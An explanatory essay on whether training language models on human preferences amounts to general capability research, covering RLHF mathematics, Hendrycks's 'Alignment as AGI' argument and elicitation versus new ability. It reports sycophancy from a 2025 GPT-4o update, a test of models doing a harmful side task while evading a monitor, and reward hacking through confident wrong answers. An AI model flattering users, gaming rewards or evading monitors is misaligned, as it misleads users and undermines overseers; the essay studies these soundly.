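# Does aligning AI to human preferences amount to building more capable general AI?

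## What do alignment, capability and preference training mean?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. In much of the practical work since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and training then shifts the model towards answers like those they picked. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his colleagues doubt that this is a good way to pursue safety. They argue that people prefer smarter models, so training on people's preferences makes models smarter in general. If so, alignment research of this kind would amount to research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

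Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and "alignment" is the loosest of them. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on rival uses of the term, describes one common usage under which a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. On that usage, alignment and capability are the same by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses a broader standard, defining an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. That standard mixes skill with conduct, since being helpful requires ability, while being honest is mostly a matter of how the assistant uses the ability it has.

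### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, a neural network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens, including web pages, reference works and source code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the largest model in the series.

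Pretraining produces a base model, which already has much of the ability that users later see in the assistant. DeepSeek's largest V4 base model scored 90.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, before any of the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. But a base model has not learned to respond the way an assistant does. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026) shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The base model correctly continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights, because pretraining had not taught it to stop after the answer.

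Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people (or, increasingly, other models) write requests with good responses and the network learns to imitate them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, explains that this step makes a model answer a question instead of continuing it. Preference training comes next. It requires less skill from people, since they only have to recognise the better of two answers and need not be able to write a good one.

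### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against it.

To collect feedback, developers have the model answer the same prompt twice. The two answers differ because the model draws each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed. A rater then picks one answer, without scoring either or giving reasons. Askell and colleagues typically asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response.

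The reward model is a second network, usually a modified copy of the language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers connect these numbers to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before language models existed:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P over all the comparisons. Suppose a rater chose A while the reward model had B two points ahead. The formula gave that choice a probability of 0.12, for a loss of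 2.13. Had A been two points ahead, the loss would have been 0.13. The large loss pushes r(A) up and r(B) down, and the scores of answers similar to each move in the same direction.

The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing A. One rater may prefer an answer because its code runs and another because it is polite, but both choices enter the reward model as the same kind of difference between two numbers.

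In the last step the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the raters, though, and a language model under enough pressure will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

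maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. The training chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says practitioners work out how best to use a "KL budget" on a model that is already strong. Preference training also uses little data compared with pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method later models followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

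Later methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). AI feedback uses a model instead of a person to rate outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the reward from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its unit tests or whether a sum matches the known answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model. Of these methods, only DPO and AI feedback count as preference training, because they rely on a person, or a stand-in for one, to rank the outputs.

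### Two pairs of answers

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the model produces these two answers:

```python
# working
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m-1] + s[m]) / 2

# broken
def median(xs):
    s = list(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m-1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The broken version never sorts the list, so for the numbers 9, 1 and 5 it returns 1, while the working function returns 5. The two answers differ in competence, meaning how well each does the task. A rater could easily miss the difference, because both functions return the right result on any list that is already sorted. A rater who tested only the list 1, 5, 9 would have no reason to prefer either.

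Now suppose a user submits a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. An honest reply would be that the prose is good but the story is not ready, because the ending depends on a letter that no character could have written. A flattering reply would be that the story is ready and the ending is especially good. Both replies are fluent and show a close reading. The same model could have written either, since it would have listed the letter if the user had asked for weaknesses. The replies differ in propensity, which means what a system tends to do among the things it can do.

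The flattering reply can also be seen as the less competent one, since the user wanted a verdict and got a wrong one, so nobody can sort such pairs by the text alone. This is a propensity pair because the model already has every ability it needs to give the honest reply. Conversely, the difference in the code pair may come from propensity rather than capability. A model may write the broken function because it can do no better, or it may be able to write the working one and fail to do so through carelessness or even by design. Rewarding the working version could therefore teach a skill or bring out one the model already has, and we can only find out which by experiment.

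RLHF handles both pairs in the same way. Askell and colleagues had already studied both kinds of judgement in 2021, when they trained models to distinguish Python code that passes its tests from code that fails, and morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. In both cases, the training data consisted of pairs with a better and a worse member.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI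 changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much the clicks alone contributed. Before launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it well. The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues is specifically about general capability, the common factor behind scores on many unrelated tasks. A model that gets better only at computing medians has gained a capability but almost no general capability.

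Developers have practical reasons to measure capability separately from propensity. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses will fail a virology test even if it knows the subject. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it therefore ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots of the model and on a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained against giving harmful answers. It used the highest score on each test to estimate the model's maximum capability.

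A single test score can reflect both a model's capability and its propensity. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes a test in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without alerting an automated monitor. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. The gap is partly due to propensity, since Haiku often declined to try, and partly due to capability, since the monitor caught most of the attempts it did make, but the 6% alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

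A model can score higher than another on capability but lower on a test of alignment. Opus 5.5 scores slightly above Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 169.12 to 167.93. But Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs more often on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state what it believes to be false under pressure. Opus 5.5 did better on most of the misleading behaviours that Anthropic looked for in some 4,100 simulated sessions. Two models from one company cannot establish a trend, but they show that a higher capability score does not determine how honest a model will be on a given test.

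### What preference training does in 2026

RLHF was central to post-training when OpenAI built InstructGPT, but it no longer is. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, still used about a million preference pairs and ended with a short run of training with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek reversed the proportions in R1, published in 2025. The long reinforcement learning run used verifiable rewards on reasoning problems, and general preference reward models were used only in the last stage, to refine the result. Lambert now describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training". In his account, the preference stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in capability, while verifiable rewards raise performance in areas like mathematics.

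Human raters now play a smaller role even in the preference stage. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the conventional reward model with a language model that grades answers against written rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, still has a stage called RLHF but collects no new human labels for it, because an existing reward model supplies all the scores.

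The leading American laboratories publish less, and Lambert points out that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. But Anthropic was still using crowd workers for "preference selection" in July 2026. In 2025, OpenAI said it considers whether users like an answer, along with whether it is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. So preferences are still part of training, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a leading model's ability or conduct comes from them.

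This matters for the objection because verifiable rewards have replaced preferences on many of the tasks that seemed to support it best. A laboratory that wants working code can run unit tests instead of asking a rater to judge the code pair. Human or AI preferences are still used for what no program can check. That includes the flattery pair, but also much ordinary competence, such as making a sound legal argument or a sensible research plan. DeepSeek ties preferences and competence even more closely together by training the same network to get better at both writing answers and grading them.

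### Which definition of AGI does the argument need?

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure and in whether they set a single threshold or a scale. OpenAI's charter, which Jha and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This threshold depends on autonomy and the economy as well as intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework uses a scale with several grades. A "competent AGI" on this scale matches the median skilled adult at many different kinds of mental work, and it can also pick up new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the framework separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do).

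*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to split cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the scores illustrate the method but are a poor guide to current AI. The definition deliberately leaves out economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that it also leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether performance under careful prompting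 is enough.

The objection requires only that preference training move models towards AGI across many kinds of task at once, not that it ever produce AGI by itself. Judging that requires a broad scale rather than a single threshold, which favours DeepMind's levels or the ten-domain score over OpenAI's charter. The ten-domain score also shows where a gain falls. On this measure, preference training that improved a model's mathematics, writing and reasoning would count as progress towards AGI, while training that only made it flatter users less mostly would not.

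Some improvements count as both capability and alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues treat avoiding hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, as part of memory retrieval, which they class as a cognitive ability. Askell and colleagues had earlier put giving accurate information under honesty, which they class as part of alignment. Training a model to stop making things up therefore raises its AGI score by the first account and improves its alignment by the second.

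## What is the argument that preference alignment is AGI research?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. Hendrycks, a co-author, contributed short lists of arguments for and against working on most of the research areas it covers. The list against alignment opens with a three-sentence argument called "Alignment as AGI". Hendrycks argues that getting AIs to satisfy our preferences is "such a broad mandate that it requires building AGI". He adds that humans prefer smarter models, so when developers align AIs to people's choices between more and less competent answers, "we're training the AIs to be generally smarter".

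With the missing steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Aligning an AI means getting it to satisfy people's preferences.
2. People's preferences cover so much that only an AGI could satisfy them.
3. People prefer smarter models.
4. In practice, alignment trains models on preferences between outputs that differ in competence.
5. Training of that kind makes a model smarter in general, and not only better at the tasks in the comparisons.
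6. Safety researchers should not do work that makes models smarter in general.
7. Therefore, safety researchers should not work on aligning AI to preferences.

The original doesn't state the rule about what safety researchers should do, but the argument needs it because the list's heading says that we should *not* work on alignment, and being smarter is not a fault in itself. Raters see answers, not models, so the premise about "smarter models" has to mean that raters tend to pick the answer a smarter model would have given.

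### Where the argument came from

In 2020, preference learning did not look like a route to general intelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) that researchers had proposed it only for closed-world tasks, such as recommending films or getting a simulated figure to do a backflip.

Two years later, developers were using human feedback to train language models on summarisation, question-answering and code. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) responded with an early version of the argument. They wrote that task preferences are often "styled as 'human values'", but that training on them can amount to making models more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They added that recommender, advertising, search and translation systems also use human feedback to improve.

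The same paper introduced the idea of a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of improving a safety metric. Such a gain has a mixed effect on safety, since a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts, made minimizing these externalities one of its three pillars. Hendrycks co-wrote the fifth post, which says that learning task preferences has "obvious externalities: humans prefer smarter models".

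In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that the effect depends on which preferences a researcher models, and that training on task preferences "can" raise intelligence. The 2024 version of the argument omits these qualifications.

The fifth post and *Safetywashing* also use "alignment" differently. In the post, it means reducing the hazards of models that pursue the wrong goals, and it includes work on honesty, on moral decision-making and on making models averse to power. In *Safetywashing*, it means how well an AI follows its operators' goals, and its benchmarks test helpfulness and instruction-following. The 2024 argument against "alignment" is therefore an argument against what the post called task preference learning, and it doesn't apply to most of what the post called alignment.

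### Three claims in one argument

The argument conflates three claims that could each be true without the others, one about what people want, one about what training does, and one about what safety researchers should work on.

The idea that satisfying all our preferences would require AGI assumes that people want some things only an AGI could provide, and that "aligned" means the AI actually provides them. The first assumption is easy to accept, since many people want every disease cured. But the idea only describes an end point, and a field can work towards an end point that requires AGI without doing AGI research. If curing every disease requires AGI, then so does fully achieving the aims of medicine, but getting hospital staff to wash their hands is still not AGI research.

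For preference training to make models generally smarter, the outputs being compared must differ in competence, and raters must notice and reward the difference. Training must then give the model new ability, not just draw out what it could already do. The gain must also spread to tasks that have little in common with the ones in the comparisons. If any of these conditions fails, people may still get a model they like better, but not a generally smarter one.

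Satisfying everything people want could require an AGI even if training on their preferences doesn't make a model more generally capable. Suppose a model writes a working median function six times in ten and has never produced a correct proof of some hard theorem. Raters compare its answers, and after training it writes the working function nearly every time. For the theorem, raters can only compare failed proofs. If they pick the tidier one, the model learns to write tidier failed proofs. Training has made the model more reliable at something it could already do, but people still want the theorem proved, and satisfying every wish of that sort may still take an AGI. Real training may well work differently, but the range of things people want isn't evidence either way.

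People's preferences conflict, so perhaps no AI could satisfy them all, however capable. Each round of preference training might still make models smarter.

The argument also needs a rule for when work that makes models smarter doesn't count as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly recommend that safety research improve the balance between safety and general capability, but they suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Preference training that made a model slightly smarter and much more honest would satisfy the first rule but not the second. Ren and colleagues nearly settle the question by defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

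There are two reasons for wanting a rule like this. One is harm. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from Hendrycks's textbook, warns that safety research may unintentionally accelerate AI capabilities. The other is waste. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of *Safetywashing* by the same researchers, suggests that safety may have only a small computing budget once AI is automating AI research, and opposes spending it on goals "roughly equivalent to maximizing intelligence", which others will pursue anyway. These reasons partly conflict. If companies will do the work regardless, it is a poor use of safety money, but a safety researcher who does it will hardly speed anything up. Researchers disagree about whether to adopt such a rule at all.

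### How far the paper endorses it

*Safetywashing* lists "Alignment as AGI" as one of three arguments against working on alignment, but it does not simply assert that alignment is AGI research. Hendrycks's lists of arguments for and against appear under the heading "Dubious Intuitive Arguments", and their stated purpose is to show that such arguments are a fragile guide to research. The three arguments in favour include the opposite view, that alignment is about aimability (how readily people can direct an AI) rather than how much the AI can do. Ren and colleagues say that measurement should decide between the two views.

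Ren and colleagues largely side with the sceptics. After finding that two popular benchmarks of human preference rose with general capability across the models they tested, they call many of the distinctions between alignment and capability "distinctions without a difference". They ask what makes preference alignment a distinct and pressing area of safety research, and conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding such research. In their forum summary, they limit this objection to abstract, top-down arguments that make claims about deep learning, and say that broader speculation about risk can be useful. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2024 version, they don't mention alignment, but recommend that safety research prioritise metrics that are not highly correlated with scale.

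"Alignment as AGI" is itself an abstract verbal argument, with several deductive steps, about what deep learning does. By the paper's own standard, nobody should rely on it without evidence, and the paper's evidence does not test the argument's central step. The correlations compare different finished models, but testing whether preference training makes a model generally smarter would require comparing the same model before and after that training. In the discussion under the forum summary, one author agreed that the correlations do not establish an intrinsic or causal connection.

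### Business tasks and bad preferences

Hendrycks raises two more objections. The first is that alignment has become "business alignment", in which researchers reduce human values to preferences, and preferences to opinions about commercial tasks such as code completion, summarisation and copy-editing. A model that does well on these tasks may be a better product without being closer to human values in a broader sense.

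*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this argument. It reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024 and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. It also quotes a critic who says that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". However, its sample leaned towards preferences from the start, because it gathered papers through citations to four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper and two on training assistants to be helpful and harmless. The figures therefore describe the research tradition that grew out of RLHF better than they describe alignment research as a whole.

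Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, compared the reasons raters wrote for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, with what people in a separate survey said they wanted from AI in general. The raters' reasons were mostly about whether an answer was correct and direct, which supports the premise that the outputs in preference data differ in competence. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the survey. But Bell and colleagues caution against reading too much into this contrast, because raters seldom mention principles that a model already follows, and safety rarely comes up in ordinary requests even if it matters enormously when it does.

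A rater's choice can also look like a judgement of competence when it isn't one. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers are requests for clarification, and the longer one lists the unfamiliar words. The rater preferred the longer answer because the shorter one sounded a little snarky and dismissive, but an observer might attribute the choice to the extra detail.

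The other related objection is that many preferences are not worth satisfying, such as some people's desire to hurt others. Revealed preferences, which we infer from what people do, include choices they regret the next day, and a system that optimises for them can become addictive, as Hendrycks says of TikTok's algorithm. Stated preferences shift with the wording of the question. Idealised preferences, which people would have if they were fully informed, are more attractive in theory, but nobody can compute them.

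This objection is in tension with "Alignment as AGI". If misunderstanding, impulse or flattery often drives people's choices, then those choices are a worse signal of competence as well as of human values, and training on them should do less to make a model smarter. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks in 2025 may have been partly an example of this.

Hendrycks makes a similar argument against scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AIs whose work people can't fully evaluate. He describes its goal as getting superhuman AIs to do what we want, and argues that this, too, is so broad that it calls for research on superintelligent capabilities. He also argues that once models outgrow the labels ordinary people can supply, developers will need better feedback to keep improving them, so a method that supplies it removes an obstacle to capability. According to the list on the other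 side, without such methods nobody could check a superhuman system's code for subtle sabotage. Ren and colleagues again side with the sceptics, describing many existing methods as "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

### Would training on human values avoid the problem?

Hendrycks's alternative is machine ethics, the attempt to build AIs that behave ethically. Researchers would model intrinsic goods and normative factors rather than which summary or program people like better. Intrinsic goods include pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and normative factors are the considerations that bear on whether an act is right, such as impartiality and special obligations to others. The fifth post proposes ways to use such models, including an "artificial conscience" that could block morally suspect actions before an agent takes them, and a "moral parliament" that would judge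 an agent's decisions by the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders, so that the answer didn't depend on a single moral theory.

The post gives two reasons to model values such as wellbeing rather than task preferences. Such values should stay relevant if the world changes drastically, whereas a preference about book summaries may not. Hendrycks also writes that capabilities externalities are "readily avoidable" as long as researchers don't model task preferences. He lists the objection that ethics may be too unsettled to hand over to a machine, in which case modelling people's preferences might be safer than committing to explicit moral theories.

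If a broad mandate is enough to make preference alignment AGI research, then machine ethics is AGI research too. An AI that fully promoted human wellbeing would have to cure diseases and prevent wars, which requires AGI at least as much as satisfying our preferences does. The post discusses advanced systems that might make superhuman forecasts of an action's long-run effects on people's wellbeing, though it warns that such research could raise capability.

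It does better against the claim about training, though only in some forms. Hendrycks concedes that a model with a better general understanding of the world will also understand morality better. He advises researchers to use whatever understanding a model already has and not to build better world models for the sake of ethics. Teaching a model to recognise wrongdoing may therefore overlap with teaching it about the world, but getting it to act on what it recognises need not. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 models, scores on a test of moral knowledge rose with general capability, while scores on two tests of conduct did not. They suggest that the difference between knowledge and propensity explains this, but warn readers never to rely on such a distinction without measuring.

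*Beyond Preferences* includes a small test of the alternative. Bell and colleagues trained one model on written principles inferred only from raters' choices, and another on principles drawn from raters' reasons and people's general statements of values. The two performed about equally on reasoning and bias benchmarks, but the second put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. This fits Hendrycks's hope that training on values need not raise capability. It fits the rest of his argument less well, because the principles inferred from ordinary preferences gave no clear advantage in reasoning either. The evidence is weak in both directions, because both models were trained on written principles rather than directly on raters' choices.

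If machine ethics avoids making models smarter, it does so because the options it compares differ in conduct rather than competence. Preference training can use the same kind of comparison. Raters could choose between an honest and a flattering reply from the same model about a short story that isn't ready to send out, and the model would learn no new skill from their choice. Hendrycks and Mazeika allowed for this in 2022 when they wrote that the effect depends on the preferences modelled. On that version of the argument, the problem is comparisons that reward competence, whether the people who collect them call the result preferences or values.

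## Does training on preferences have to make a model smarter?

"Alignment as AGI" argues that a model becomes smarter in general by learning from comparisons between more and less competent answers. This does not follow mathematically. Preference training makes a model's answers more competent only if, among the answers it already writes, the higher-scoring ones are more competent on average. If they are less competent, the training makes its answers worse. Even when they are more competent, the most direct result is that the model succeeds more often at things it could already do, which may not be enough to support the paper's claim.

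### How competence changes during training

In the RLHF objective, β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Let λ stand for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. For any one prompt, the best possible model is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training takes the probability each answer had at the start and multiplies it by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on this formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

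*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = (1/λ)·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z). If we put this into the objective for any candidate model μ, we get

E_μ[r] − (1/λ)·KL(μ ‖ π₀) = (1/λ)·log Z − (1/λ)·KL(μ ‖ π)

The log Z term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when μ and π are identical, so π is the single best solution.

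Now let c(y) be the competence of an answer, for instance 1 if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't. To see what happens to average competence as λ grows, take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate. The derivative of log Z is the model's current average reward, so each answer's probability changes at the rate

dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) · (r(y) − E[r])

An answer becomes more common for as long as it scores above the current average. Multiplying by c(y) and adding up over all answers gives

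dE[c]/dλ = E[c·r] − E[c]·E[r] = Cov(c, r)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded measure of a model's behaviour and use it to explain why preference training can increase flattery. The covariance between competence and reward is positive when better answers tend to score higher and negative when they tend to score lower. The training objective doesn't include competence, so competence rises only to the extent that it correlates with reward among the answers the model currently writes. The same is true of politeness and length.

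When answers are either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. The push is therefore strongest on problems the model solves about half the time, and it is zero on problems it always or never solves.

### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and raters who see a right and a wrong answer pick the right one 80% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that all right answers have the same reward, and so do all wrong answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for a right answer is then higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. Training multiplies the weight of a right answer relative to a wrong one by 4 at λ = 1 and by 16 at λ = 2. The odds of success start at 1 to 4 and become 4 to 4 (a 50% success rate) at λ = 1 and 16 to 4 (80%) at λ = 2.

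But suppose the wrong answer sounds more confident, and raters pick the right one only 40% of the time. Each unit of λ then multiplies the odds of success by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The first unit lowers the success rate to about 14%, and the second lowers it to 10%.

| Starting success | Raters pick the right answer | Success at λ = 1 | Success at λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% of the time | 50% | 80% |
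| 20% | 50% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% of the time | 14% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 80% of the time | 4 in a million | 16 in a million |

Raters could realistically do worse than a coin flip on some questions. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. On roughly 30 to 40% of these, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake.

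The raters in the last row of the table are as good as those in the first, but the answer is much rarer. Training again multiplies the answer's weight by 16, but the model still almost never produces it.

The covariance at the start of training also doesn't determine how training ends. Suppose a model gives a plain wrong answer 60% of the time, a right answer 39% of the time and a polished wrong answer 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The reward for a right answer is well above the initial average of 0.42, so the success rate rises at first, reaching 57% at λ = 1. But the probability of a polished wrong answer grows proportionally faster. The average reward soon passes 1, and the success rate then falls to 38% at λ = 2 and 9% at λ = 3.

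Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern, where a reward correlates with the true goal under the starting model's behaviour but stops correlating with it under optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout optimisation or reverses exactly once. So even if raters favour competence on the whole, the model can still become less competent if developers optimise hard enough against a reward model trained on those raters' preferences.

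### Three senses of "smarter"

"Smarter" could mean a model succeeds more often on its first try (pass@1). It could also mean the model solves more problems when it gets k tries at each and only one has to succeed (pass@k), or that it gets better at tasks nobody trained it on.

The formula supports a gain in pass@1 whenever the covariance stays positive, but the gain in pass@k is often much smaller. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model in the worked example starts at 20%, so it already succeeds within ten tries 89% of the time and within fifty tries almost always. Training that raises its first-try success to 80% therefore adds only about 11 percentage points at ten tries and almost nothing at fifty.

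pass@k can even fall while pass@1 rises. Add a second problem, which the model solves 5% of the time and on which raters pick the right answer only 20% of the time. At λ = 2, success on the first problem is 80% as before, but on the second it drops to 0.3%. Average success on one try rises from 12.5% to 40%, while average success within ten tries falls from 65% to 52%. The model has become more reliable, but it now solves fewer of the problems that it could have solved with some persistence.

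Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k at large k to estimate the limits of what a model can do. They note that a model with many tries at a maths problem may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so they read a sample of the solutions by hand. They also note that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries, so k has to stay within a practical range. Pass@k also requires a way to check answers, and much of what raters judge has none.

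The formula treats every prompt as a separate problem with its own set of answers. If models worked that way, training on the median function would not help a model write sorting algorithms, let alone do chemistry. But "generally smarter" means better at tasks the model wasn't trained on, so the argument depends most on transfer between tasks, which the formula leaves out.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

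A rise in pass@1 with little change in pass@k suggests elicitation, or getting a model to show ability it already has. For example, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training with automatic rewards but solved afterwards. When given 64 tries at each problem, the model could solve all 29 before this training.

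Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the difference in terms of "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and training. Training that only changes how common these behaviours are is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set creates capability. They sort behaviours into four groups by how hard they are to reach:

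- behaviours that the model already produces regularly
- behaviours that are rare but turn up if someone samples enough
- behaviours behind a "barrier", which require a chain of steps that are each unlikely
- behaviours that the model cannot produce at all

In their view, preference training that keeps a model close to its starting point mostly affects behaviours the model already shows often or would show if sampled enough times.

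The change can still be sudden. By the formula, a rare answer overtakes a common one once λ times the reward gap exceeds the logarithm of how many times more common the other answer is. For the one-in-a-million answer, with a gap of 1.39, this happens at about λ = 10. Success rises from 6% at λ = 8 to 94% at λ = 12. To anyone who checked the model only at those two points, an ability would seem to appear suddenly, although training had only multiplied weights.

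In the strictest sense this is elicitation, because the starting model could always have produced the answer. But it had a 0.03% chance of finding it within 256 tries, so anyone who used pass@256 as the test would conclude that training had created a new ability. The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one depends on how many tries we allow, and Li and Liu accept that accessible support is relative to a budget.

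*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues more firmly that RLHF cannot extend a model's capabilities, because it can only reweight what the starting model already produces. If the starting model gives a correct line of reasoning a probability of exactly zero, reweighting leaves it at zero. This is true but rules out very little, because language models give at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts, as Li and Liu observe.

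Researchers have proposed other ways to tell whether training gives a model a new ability or brings out one it already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model may score zero before training in either case. They propose measuring how much useful information training adds to the model. For each training example, they take the model's loss when it first sees the example, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. Bringing out an existing ability may take very little information, whereas a new one has to be learned from the data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead looks at how long a program has to be to get strong performance out of a given model. In experiments on maths, translation and following instructions,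 strong performance was possible after pretraining but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. These results fit the view that most of the ability comes from pretraining and that post-training makes it much easier to reach.

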